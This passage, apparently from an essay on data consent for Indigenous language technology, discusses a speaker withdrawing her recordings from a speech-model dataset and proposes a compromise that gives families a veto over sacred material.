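The community can easily leave out her own recordings before a sale, and it loses very little by doing so, because a speech model learns almost as much from 24 speakers as from 25. Te Hiku's app avoids the problem by collecting only what learners choose to share. Removing recordings after training is much harder, so the community needs to ask people before the first sale.

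But she can't withdraw the language itself, because other speakers use the same sounds and grammar, and a model trained on their recordings will work on her speech too. If she could stop them from selling their recordings, one person would control everyone else's speech. A fair compromise would let her withdraw her own recordings and give particular families or elders a veto over sacred material, but allow other speakers to license the rest. She should also keep her access to any shared benefits, so that her children can still use a speech recogniser at school even if she refuses to sell a lament.
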